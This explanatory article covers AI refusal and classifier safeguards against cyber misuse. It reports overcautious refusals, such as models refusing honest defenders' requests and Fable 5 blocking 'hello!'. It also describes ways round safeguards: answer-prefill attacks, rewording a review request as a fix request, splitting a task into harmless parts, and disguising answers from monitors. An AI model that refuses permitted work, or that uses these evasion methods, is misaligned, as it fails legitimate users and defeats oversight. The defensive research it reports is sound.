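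Their own defence uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at regular intervals while the model is writing, and stops the answer if it finds signs of harm. In the open models they tested, it caught nearly all harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens. The state they examined separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the text grew longer, so a model can hold the information needed to stop and still keep writing. Yong and Bach saw something similar in models that labelled requests as harmful and then complied.

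Bach and colleagues tried to strengthen safety training where it had been weakest. They identified tokens to which the pretrained model gave a higher probability than the safety-trained one did, most of them punctuation and formatting, and penalised them in harmful contexts. Test attacks that supplied the start of the model's answer then succeeded 14.8% of the time against Llama 3.1, down from 90.1%, with little change in the model's general ability. Against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the rate fell only from 85.9% to 44.3%.

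Work on the problem continued in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. In *SAVeR²*, training a model to reason about safety kept the divergence high throughout answers to harmful requests and low on ordinary ones. *ShallowDefend*, which still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, has the model assess a request before it commits to an answer. As Qi and colleagues caution, divergence measures how far a model has changed, not whether it has changed for the better, so any claim of deeper alignment also needs tests against attacks.

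### Where refusal sits in the network

Refusal can be located by layer in the network as well as by position in the answer. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 3.1. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

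Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method affects which of these parts produce a refusal. They took pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and trained each in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with written reasoning, and on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They then swapped the models' internal activity between matched harmful and harmless requests to estimate how much each part contributed to refusing.

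In all three models, training on reasoning produced the most distinct internal pattern for separating harmful from harmless requests. The patterns from training on examples and on preferences were closer to each other than to that one. Other results varied by model. In Llama, training on examples gave the largest role to one attention head, which worked against refusal, while the other two methods gave feed-forward blocks a larger role. In Gemma, training on examples and training on preferences both spread refusal fairly evenly over many parts. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated under all three methods.

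The models also differed in their behaviour. Each cell below gives the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, followed by the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model | Pretrained only | Examples | Examples with reasoning | Preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
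| Qwen3 | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training stopped the most jailbreaks, but the resulting models refused about a third of the harmless requests, which would be a serious drawback for people who defend networks. The comparison is imperfect because preference training requires pairs of answers and so used a different dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that good safety training should have three properties. Refusal should not depend on a few fragile parts, strengthening it should not damage the model's general ability, and developers should be able to correct it with small, local changes. No method they tried achieved all three. When they pushed Llama's internal activity strongly towards refusal, its score on 200 multiple-choice questions fell from around 30% to between 0% and 4%, well below what guessing would score, so the model had stopped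 giving usable answers. Gemma kept its ability under the same treatment, but where training on examples had spread refusal widely, adjusting a single attention head made little difference. This pattern across nine trained models does not prove that the three properties can never go together.

Researchers do not yet agree on what determines how refusal is laid out inside a model. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found that in three small open models a component in the middle layers starts the refusal and later attention heads amplify it, though the locations of these parts differ between models. One of the three was Qwen3, in which Nguyen and colleagues had found that attention heads matter little. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes the difference between concentrated and spread-out refusal to the training recipe rather than the model's design, but Nguyen and colleagues found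 that both play a part.

### Losing refusal by accident

Companies often train a finished model further for a particular job, and this can remove some of its refusals even when nobody is attacking it. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the share to 15.4%. Most of the increase came within the first ten training updates.

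The likely cause is again the opening of the answer. Llama 2 had learned to begin helpful answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", but the new examples began directly with the answer. Training therefore made large changes to the first few tokens, which probably disrupted refusals because they begin there too. When the researchers limited how far the first five tokens could change, the model answered only 3.2% of harmful requests after either task and learned both tasks almost as well as without the limit. The limit also blocked most deliberate attempts to train refusal away, but it can protect a model only while the developer controls the training. Criminals who download an open-weight model can train it without the limit.

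To save memory, operators sometimes store a model's record of the conversation with less numerical precision. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports that this can weaken refusal. Its remedy stores the most sensitive parts of the record differently and recovers up to 97% of the lost safety behaviour without retraining.

### From small open models to commercial products

Most of these measurements come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, since researchers need access to a model's internals to make them. Nguyen and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their findings hold for larger models. Their results also vary slightly between runs. When they tested one model twice under the same conditions, it changed its response to 7% of the harmless prompts. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that shallow refusal is not confined to small models, but it is a single case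 and does not show where refusal sits inside that model.

These experiments also did not measure the protection of a complete commercial product, where layers outside the model may still block an answer that the model should have refused.

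## Why the wording of a request does not show whether it is criminal

Better training can help a model recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. In cybersecurity, though, even a correctly interpreted request often doesn't show whether the user is a criminal. Someone who asks how to get into a company's network may be testing it for the company or preparing to steal from it, and both need the same answer. The difference is who they are and whether the network's owner has given permission, and users can lie about either.

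Other requests are harmful whoever makes them. If a user asks for a message threatening to publish a company's stolen files unless it pays, the user's job is irrelevant, because nobody can have permission to extort money. Refusal training suits such requests best because the text alone is enough to decide whether to refuse.

### How much the text reveals

Probability theory gives a way to measure what a request reveals about its sender:

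odds of an attacker after reading = odds before reading × P(request | attacker) ÷ P(request | defender)

The two P terms are the probabilities that an attacker and a defender would write that request. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about security is an attacker. If attackers are 500 times as likely as defenders to mention a plan to steal data, mentioning one raises the chance that the sender is an attacker from 0.1% to about 33%. If both groups are equally likely to ask how a piece of malware keeps running after a restart, that question leaves the chance at 0.1%. Attackers can also leave out the plan and write what a defender would write.

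Wording can nevertheless strongly affect whether a model refuses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that might hold passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the actions were identical. Security experts who rated the actions themselves saw little defensive use for them and thought that legitimate users would rarely ask for them. This is a single example, so it does not show how often models make this mistake.

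Models can also wrongly refuse honest users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender with permission to do the work. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The table shows how refusals varied with the wording.

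| Feature of the prompt | Refused when present | Refused when absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement that the user had permission or was defending | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| The same statement, in prompts with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Requests that truthfully said the user had permission were therefore refused more often. People may mention permission mainly when they ask for something sensitive, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers removed the statements from the same prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, in which attackers often falsely claim permission.

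Attack vocabulary accounts for fewer of the refusals than the table suggests. The reported rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained it, so roughly seven in eight refusals involved prompts without it. The researchers also trained simple programs to predict refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program given only the attack words and claims of permission scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models apparently refused prompts whose meaning was close to that of an attack. Defenders routinely have to write such prompts. The models refused 34.3% of the prompts about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against intruders, but none of those about reading logs.

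These models are old, and the study counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The researchers also did not test attackers' prompts, so it is unclear how much protection the refusals gave. But claimed permission poses the same dilemma for a model of any age. Attackers can easily fool a model that accepts the claim, while a model that treats it as a warning sign penalises people for being open about their work. Without outside proof of identity or permission, a model should probably give the claim very little weight in either direction.

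### Judging the task instead of the person

Since a model cannot reliably work out what a user intends, Linder and colleagues propose judging what the answer would do. Developers would rate each kind of request on five properties. They would assess harm by how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much damage that attack could cause. They would assess benefit by how far the answer could improve a system's security and how often legitimate users ask for such help. The fifth property, the expertise the task requires, counts toward both harm and benefit, because a model that does difficult work can help an unskilled defender as much as an unskilled attacker.

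Requests about the same piece of software can contribute different amounts to an attack. Checking the software for typing errors contributes nothing. Looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing code to exploit those flaws contributes the main technical work. An agent that also finds victims and runs the code against them carries out nearly all of the attack.

Linder and colleagues measure harm one answer at a time but add up the benefit over all users, because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the total damage, while defenders gain a little from each of a very large number of answers. A developer could therefore allow a task that occasionally helps an attacker if many defenders need it and the possible damage is small. The framework doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, and its ratings depend on expert judgement. One advantage is that a user cannot change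 a rating by inventing a different reason for asking.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic similarly weighs what attackers would gain against what defenders would gain. The table lists the four categories the company uses for Fable 5, with one example of each.

| Category | Example | Reason for the line | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the possible harm is very great | Block |
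| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its defences | Professionals do it every day, but without permission it is an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | It mostly helps defenders and gives attackers little that is new | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
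| Benign | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | It improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

The problem of permission is worst in the high-risk category. Anthropic accepts that activities such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems to find weak points, are normal security work. They are risky because they imitate real attacks as closely as possible. Anthropic cannot tell from the requests whether the sender is a tester or a criminal, so it blocks both.

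Anthropic counts a search for vulnerabilities as low risk if other widely available models can find the same flaw, and as high risk if only Fable can. It wants Fable to be able to find and fix the low-risk flaws. Anthropic argues that the security profession has long regarded finding and responsibly disclosing flaws as a net benefit, because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. It blocks Fable from automatically writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.

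Basing this line on uplift is sensible, but the line must be hard to apply. When a user submits code, the user may not know what flaws it contains, and the classifier may not detect them. Whether another model could find them is even harder to determine. The line also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic published the categories only after the dispute involving Fable 5 described below. When the model was released, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as one that Anthropic would block from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Readers who took that description literally would not have expected the model to find any flaws.

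### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. It had warned for months that models of this class were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, so Fable's safeguards were the main reason it could offer the model to everyone. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

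Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then ran tests on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the same code when they asked it to. Turning the results into scripts for testing the fixes then took them several manual steps.

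A programmer often has to test a repair by trying the attack it should stop, so these scripts may be the same kind of output as the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's account.

Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors.

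At about 1 p.m. Washington time on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and worked on other models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone at about 10 p.m.

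Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which drew on a copy of the letter. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as comparable threats because none had passed the level of ability Mythos had reached. On this view, the fact that anyone had got past the safeguards on such a capable model mattered more than what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

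Some officials made the stronger claim, reported in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If so, the technique was far more serious than a way of getting simple bugs fixed. Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with any uplift specific to Mythos. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique described amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

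The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the initial call. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm whether Jassy had raised concerns beforehand (S&P Global, 2026).

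About 100 security professionals sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). The signers acknowledged that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but denied that they were uniquely good. They named several other models, including Chinese ones, that could review code in the way Amazon had described.

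Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and began changing its safeguards. A US official told Axios that the first changes did not satisfy the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic made further fixes, including the new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

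Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risk that the models "now presented", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded the government. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That does not necessarily contradict the official's account, because a safeguard can be strong overall and still need work against a particular technique.

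### Whether the safeguard failed

Under the categories Anthropic later published, most of what Fable did for Amazon's researchers was acceptable, since fixing simple flaws is benign and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use. Fable's refusal to review the code was arguably the real error because it denied a defender ordinary help, although Anthropic had chosen to accept many such false positives. Moussouris also considered the fixes acceptable. She wrote that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests" and that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

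The demonstration exploit is harder to fit into the benign or low-risk categories because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use. Anthropic's exception for things other models can do covers finding flaws, but it lists no such exception for exploiting them. Under these categories, the safeguard should have blocked the exploit. The failure was minor in terms of uplift, though, because every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

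The larger fault was in the boundary between finding flaws and fixing them. Fable had to find the flaws before it could fix them, and Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. If a rule forbids only the search, a user can get around it by openly asking for the repair. Anthropic could allow both, which would help some attackers, or forbid both, which would deny programmers help with one of their most common tasks.

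Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. She was right about the second point, since the new classifier blocks more innocent coding requests. Whether the fix is meaningful depends on its purpose. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. A user may therefore still get help finding and fixing the simple flaws, and mainly loses whatever extra skill Fable would have brought.

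Fable's extra skill is the best argument for the government's caution. Anthropic most wants to prevent Fable from finding flaws that no other public model could. But it says the flaws in Amazon's tests were mostly simple, so the comparison with weaker models cannot show whether the same wording would have led Fable to find such flaws. A better test would use code with very difficult flaws and check whether Fable revealed them when asked to repair the code. If it did, the government would have been right to worry, even though Amazon's results were harmless.

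On the public evidence, the incident does not seem serious enough to have justified withdrawing the model from everyone. Moussouris's judgement carries some weight because she had read the paper, had helped to negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work, and was not working for Anthropic. She told The Atlantic in June that the company was not paying her (Willison, 2026, *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*). But she could assess only the paper's contents, and the officials may have had evidence they did not publish.

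### Why splitting a task defeats judgement of single requests

Amazon's researchers got part of the result from the model and did the rest themselves. An attacker can do the same on a larger scale by dividing a job into small requests and combining the answers. Linder and colleagues call this request segmentation and regard it as a basic limit on any policy applied to one prompt at a time, including their own.

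Suppose a classifier could measure exactly how much of an attack each answer would provide, and blocked anything above 20%. An attacker could still get the whole attack by dividing the work into ten equal requests, each providing 10%. Lowering the limit to 5% would block a great many defenders, because an ordinary check for security flaws might well exceed it, and the attacker could get around the new limit by dividing the work into thirty equal requests.

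A reworded request still asks for something harmful, so a model that fully understood it could refuse, but when a task is split into several requests, each one may be harmless. One request might be for a program that lists the files in a folder, and another for a program that sends a file over the internet, both of which programmers often write. The harm comes from combining the programs and from whose files they are used on, and neither appears in the individual requests. *Deliberative alignment* and other training in careful reasoning therefore cannot help a model recognize the harm from one of these requests alone.

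Mistaken blocks do not help much either. If the classifier has a 5% chance of blocking each of ten harmless parts, independently, it will block at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the attacker can write any blocked part by hand or get it from another model, and to the developer the block looks like any other false positive.

Linder and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 attack, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example of how requests that each contribute little can add up to a powerful attack. They conclude that developers need safeguards that analyze many prompts together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise defines some harms as present only in several messages taken together.

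Looking at more of the conversation helps when it contains every part of the task. It helps less when the attacker uses several accounts, and hardly at all when some of the work goes to another company's model or to one running on the attacker's own computer. Even if a developer collects every part, together they may amount to a complete test of a network's defences, which a professional tester might also request. The developer would still need to know whether the network's owner had agreed to the test.

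## Classifiers that check requests and answers

Users can sometimes talk a chatbot out of refusing, and a separate classifier helps with this problem. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers run independently of the model, so they keep working after a user has overcome the model's refusals. A classifier also has a simpler job than the chatbot, since it only has to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful and doesn't have to be helpful. However, it cannot tell any better than the chatbot whether a network's owner has agreed to a test.

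### From written rules to a running check

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method on which Anthropic has built its later classifiers. It starts with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. The researchers found the permitted list essential for limiting false positives. The rest of the process has five steps:

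1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover the categories on both lists, and then answers them.
2. Software rewrites these examples in other languages, other phrasings and known styles of jailbreak, and a model invents further attacks.
3. Developers train two classifiers on the results, together with harmless text from contractors. One classifier checks requests and the other checks answers.
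4. When a user sends a request, the first classifier gives it a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request.
5. Otherwise the model begins its answer, and the second classifier produces a new score after every token. The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

Refusal training covers too few ways of wording a request, and rewriting the classifiers' training examples addresses this weakness. Because the classifiers are separate from the chatbot, developers can train them on huge numbers of disguised requests without changing how the chatbot writes. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

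The running check has to judge an answer that isn't finished. At each token t, the classifier estimates the probability pₜ that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Training adjusts it to reduce this quantity:

loss = − sum over all tokens of [y × ln pₜ + (1 − y) × ln(1 − pₜ)]

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For a harmful answer, a score of 0.9 at some token adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Later in training, the developers gradually replace each score with the highest one so far in the answer, because in deployment a single high score is enough to stop the answer. An early warning is more useful than a late one because the user keeps whatever text appeared before the stop.

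### The first tests, on weapons

Anthropic designed this system to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 tests of the system, and the tests of the successor Anthropic described in January 2026, concerned these weapons, not cybercrime.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points on a checklist of details as an answer from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours, with a margin of error from about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed successful answers to all ten questions. The most successful attempts mostly exploited the scoring, either by making the question sound innocent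 or by getting very long answers that happened to cover many points on the checklist.

Even a good classifier is little use if the surrounding software acts on its score too late. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software mistake that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more lenient version that used less computing power and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, Anthropic reports. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, participants in the bounty programme had not attacked this version. The 2025 paper therefore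 showed that one system could resist determined people and that another was practical to run, but not that a single system could do both. Anthropic now says that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this first generation.

### Checking the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed two broad ways around the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not read the request. Disguising answers also makes the model less useful. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 49% and 32%. The researchers still considered the problem serious, because the difference between those two scores suggests that attackers could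 find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

An exchange classifier checks the request first, then checks the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To save money, its developers put a cheaper classifier in front, which screened everything and passed suspicious exchanges to the better one. About 10% of traffic reached this second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not cause a refusal, so developers can make that stage very sensitive.

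The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity that the chatbot produces anyway while it writes. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. If the probe's score is high enough, the second-stage classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

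final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team exercises, the combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a difficulty. Suppose two answers have the same harmless beginning and only one goes on to become harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 50%, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight that grows exponentially with its current score z:

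weight of a token = exp(z) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all tokens in the exchange

A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so training concentrates on the passages that already look most harmful. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk break is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Computing cost is shown relative to the cost the old design added.

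| Design | High-risk breaks found | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

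Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Its clearest improvement is that it needs less compute, adding roughly 1% to what running the model takes. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the last row depends on a single break. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaks on average. If breaks happened at random, one or none would still occur about 12% of the time. The final design is probably more robust than the old one, but these figures aren't enough to show that it is more robust than the two designs in between.

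The size of the fall in refusals also depends on which earlier figure is used. Anthropic describes a refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported in 2025. But the old design, as rebuilt for these tests, had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless ones affects many people. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. A stricter filter that catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 5% stops 999 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

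The stricter filter lets through one harmful request instead of ten, but it blocks another 39,960 harmless requests, or 4,440 for each additional harmful request it stops. This is worthwhile only if one missed harmful request does more harm than 4,440 false positives. That may well be true if the request could lead to an attack on a power grid, but surely not if the answer is in security textbooks. A block is also weak evidence against a user. In this example, harmful requests make up only about 9% of what the first filter blocks and 2% of what the stricter one blocks.

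A second classifier can improve the trade-off between stopping harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. Suppose the strict filter sends only the requests it flags to another classifier, which catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Together they stop 989 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the second classifier is more likely to wrongly block a harmless request that the first has wrongly flagged.

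Developers usually decide how many false positives they can tolerate and then look for the best filter within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers. They chose the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives, such as raising the refusal rate on a public collection of longer conversations by no more than half a percentage point.

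For Fable 5, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier release and accepted many more false positives as a result. A request about cybersecurity has to look very clearly safe to get through. The larger margin also gives some protection against rewording. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 and a new wording lowers the score to 0.6. The reworded request would get through if the threshold were 0.7, but not if it were 0.3.

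### Classifiers for cybersecurity

The low refusal rates in Anthropic's weapons tests are a poor guide to cybersecurity. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with nerve gas, but harmful cyber requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, and somewhat resemble everyday programming. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say these similarities make it particularly hard to prevent cyber harm without blocking too many legitimate requests.

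Research at Google DeepMind led the company to put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of its Gemini models. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and covered only requests, not answers. In its two-stage system, a low score from the probe lets a request through, a high score blocks it, and a score in between sends it to a larger language model. In one test, the system sent 8% of requests to the larger model and made fewer errors than either the probe or the larger model alone, although the margins of error were wide. A similar combination cost about a fiftieth as much as having the larger model check every request.

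The Google researchers chose thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms on requests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice for Fable 5. Both choices may be reasonable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much older and weaker model and an attacker would gain less from it.

OpenAI first applied safeguards for what it calls "High" cyber capability to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For Astra, a more capable successor, OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a reasoning model assigns the answer to one of OpenAI's threat categories and blocks high-risk answers. For users outside OpenAI's programme for vetted professionals, it also blocks some dual-use work, including large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and linking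 several exploits into one attack.

A topic filter probably saves less effort in cybersecurity than in biology, because so many programming conversations touch on security. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor Astra's internal activity. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Honest users whose answers are cleared experience only a brief delay. Because patterns of internal activity differ between models, OpenAI has to train and adjust these classifiers for each one.

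The most detailed public figures for a cyber classifier come from a smaller developer, Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for the company's Beam model on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work. They labelled passages rather than whole conversations because a single label for a conversation would mark a polite refusal as harmful whenever it followed a harmful request. The probe also keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for a new token can depend on earlier messages.

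The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3, a large Chinese language model, to read the text. The probe still missed about one harmful passage in fourteen, and the real miss rate could be higher. Another AI model labelled the passages and left unlabelled any it could not classify, so the test probably left out many of the borderline cases that make cybersecurity hard. However, an attack usually involves several harmful passages, and the probe may need to catch only one of them.

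### False positives and the switch to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker Claude model answers it instead. A false positive then does less harm, because a programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer, if perhaps a worse one. Anthropic can therefore set a lower threshold for blocking than it could if every block ended in a refusal. Fallback works best when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra skill. If any help would be harmful, as with writing ransomware, safety still depends on the weaker model and its own safeguards.

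Anthropic says the classifier it added after the dispute with the US government blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier fails, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly flags more coding and debugging requests. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies it.

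They also cannot tell how well the new classifier handles other techniques, since its developers trained it with this one in mind. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote of defences against prompt injection that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". An attacker who fails can try again, so even a 1% chance of success per attempt adds up. That standard is a little harsh here, given how little Amazon's technique unlocked.

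Security professionals object more to the requests that classifiers block than to the ones they miss. Willison agreed with Katie Moussouris's defence of the requests in Amazon's tests, and added that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. On this view, a classifier that interferes with debugging leaves software less safe even if it also hinders attackers.

Some complaints concerned requests that had little to do with hacking. Users reported that Fable 5 blocked a session containing only the word "hello!" and refused to edit a security architect's résumé, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* also puts the share of fallbacks at under 5%, a figure that appears to cover all topics and not just mistaken blocks. Before releasing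 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

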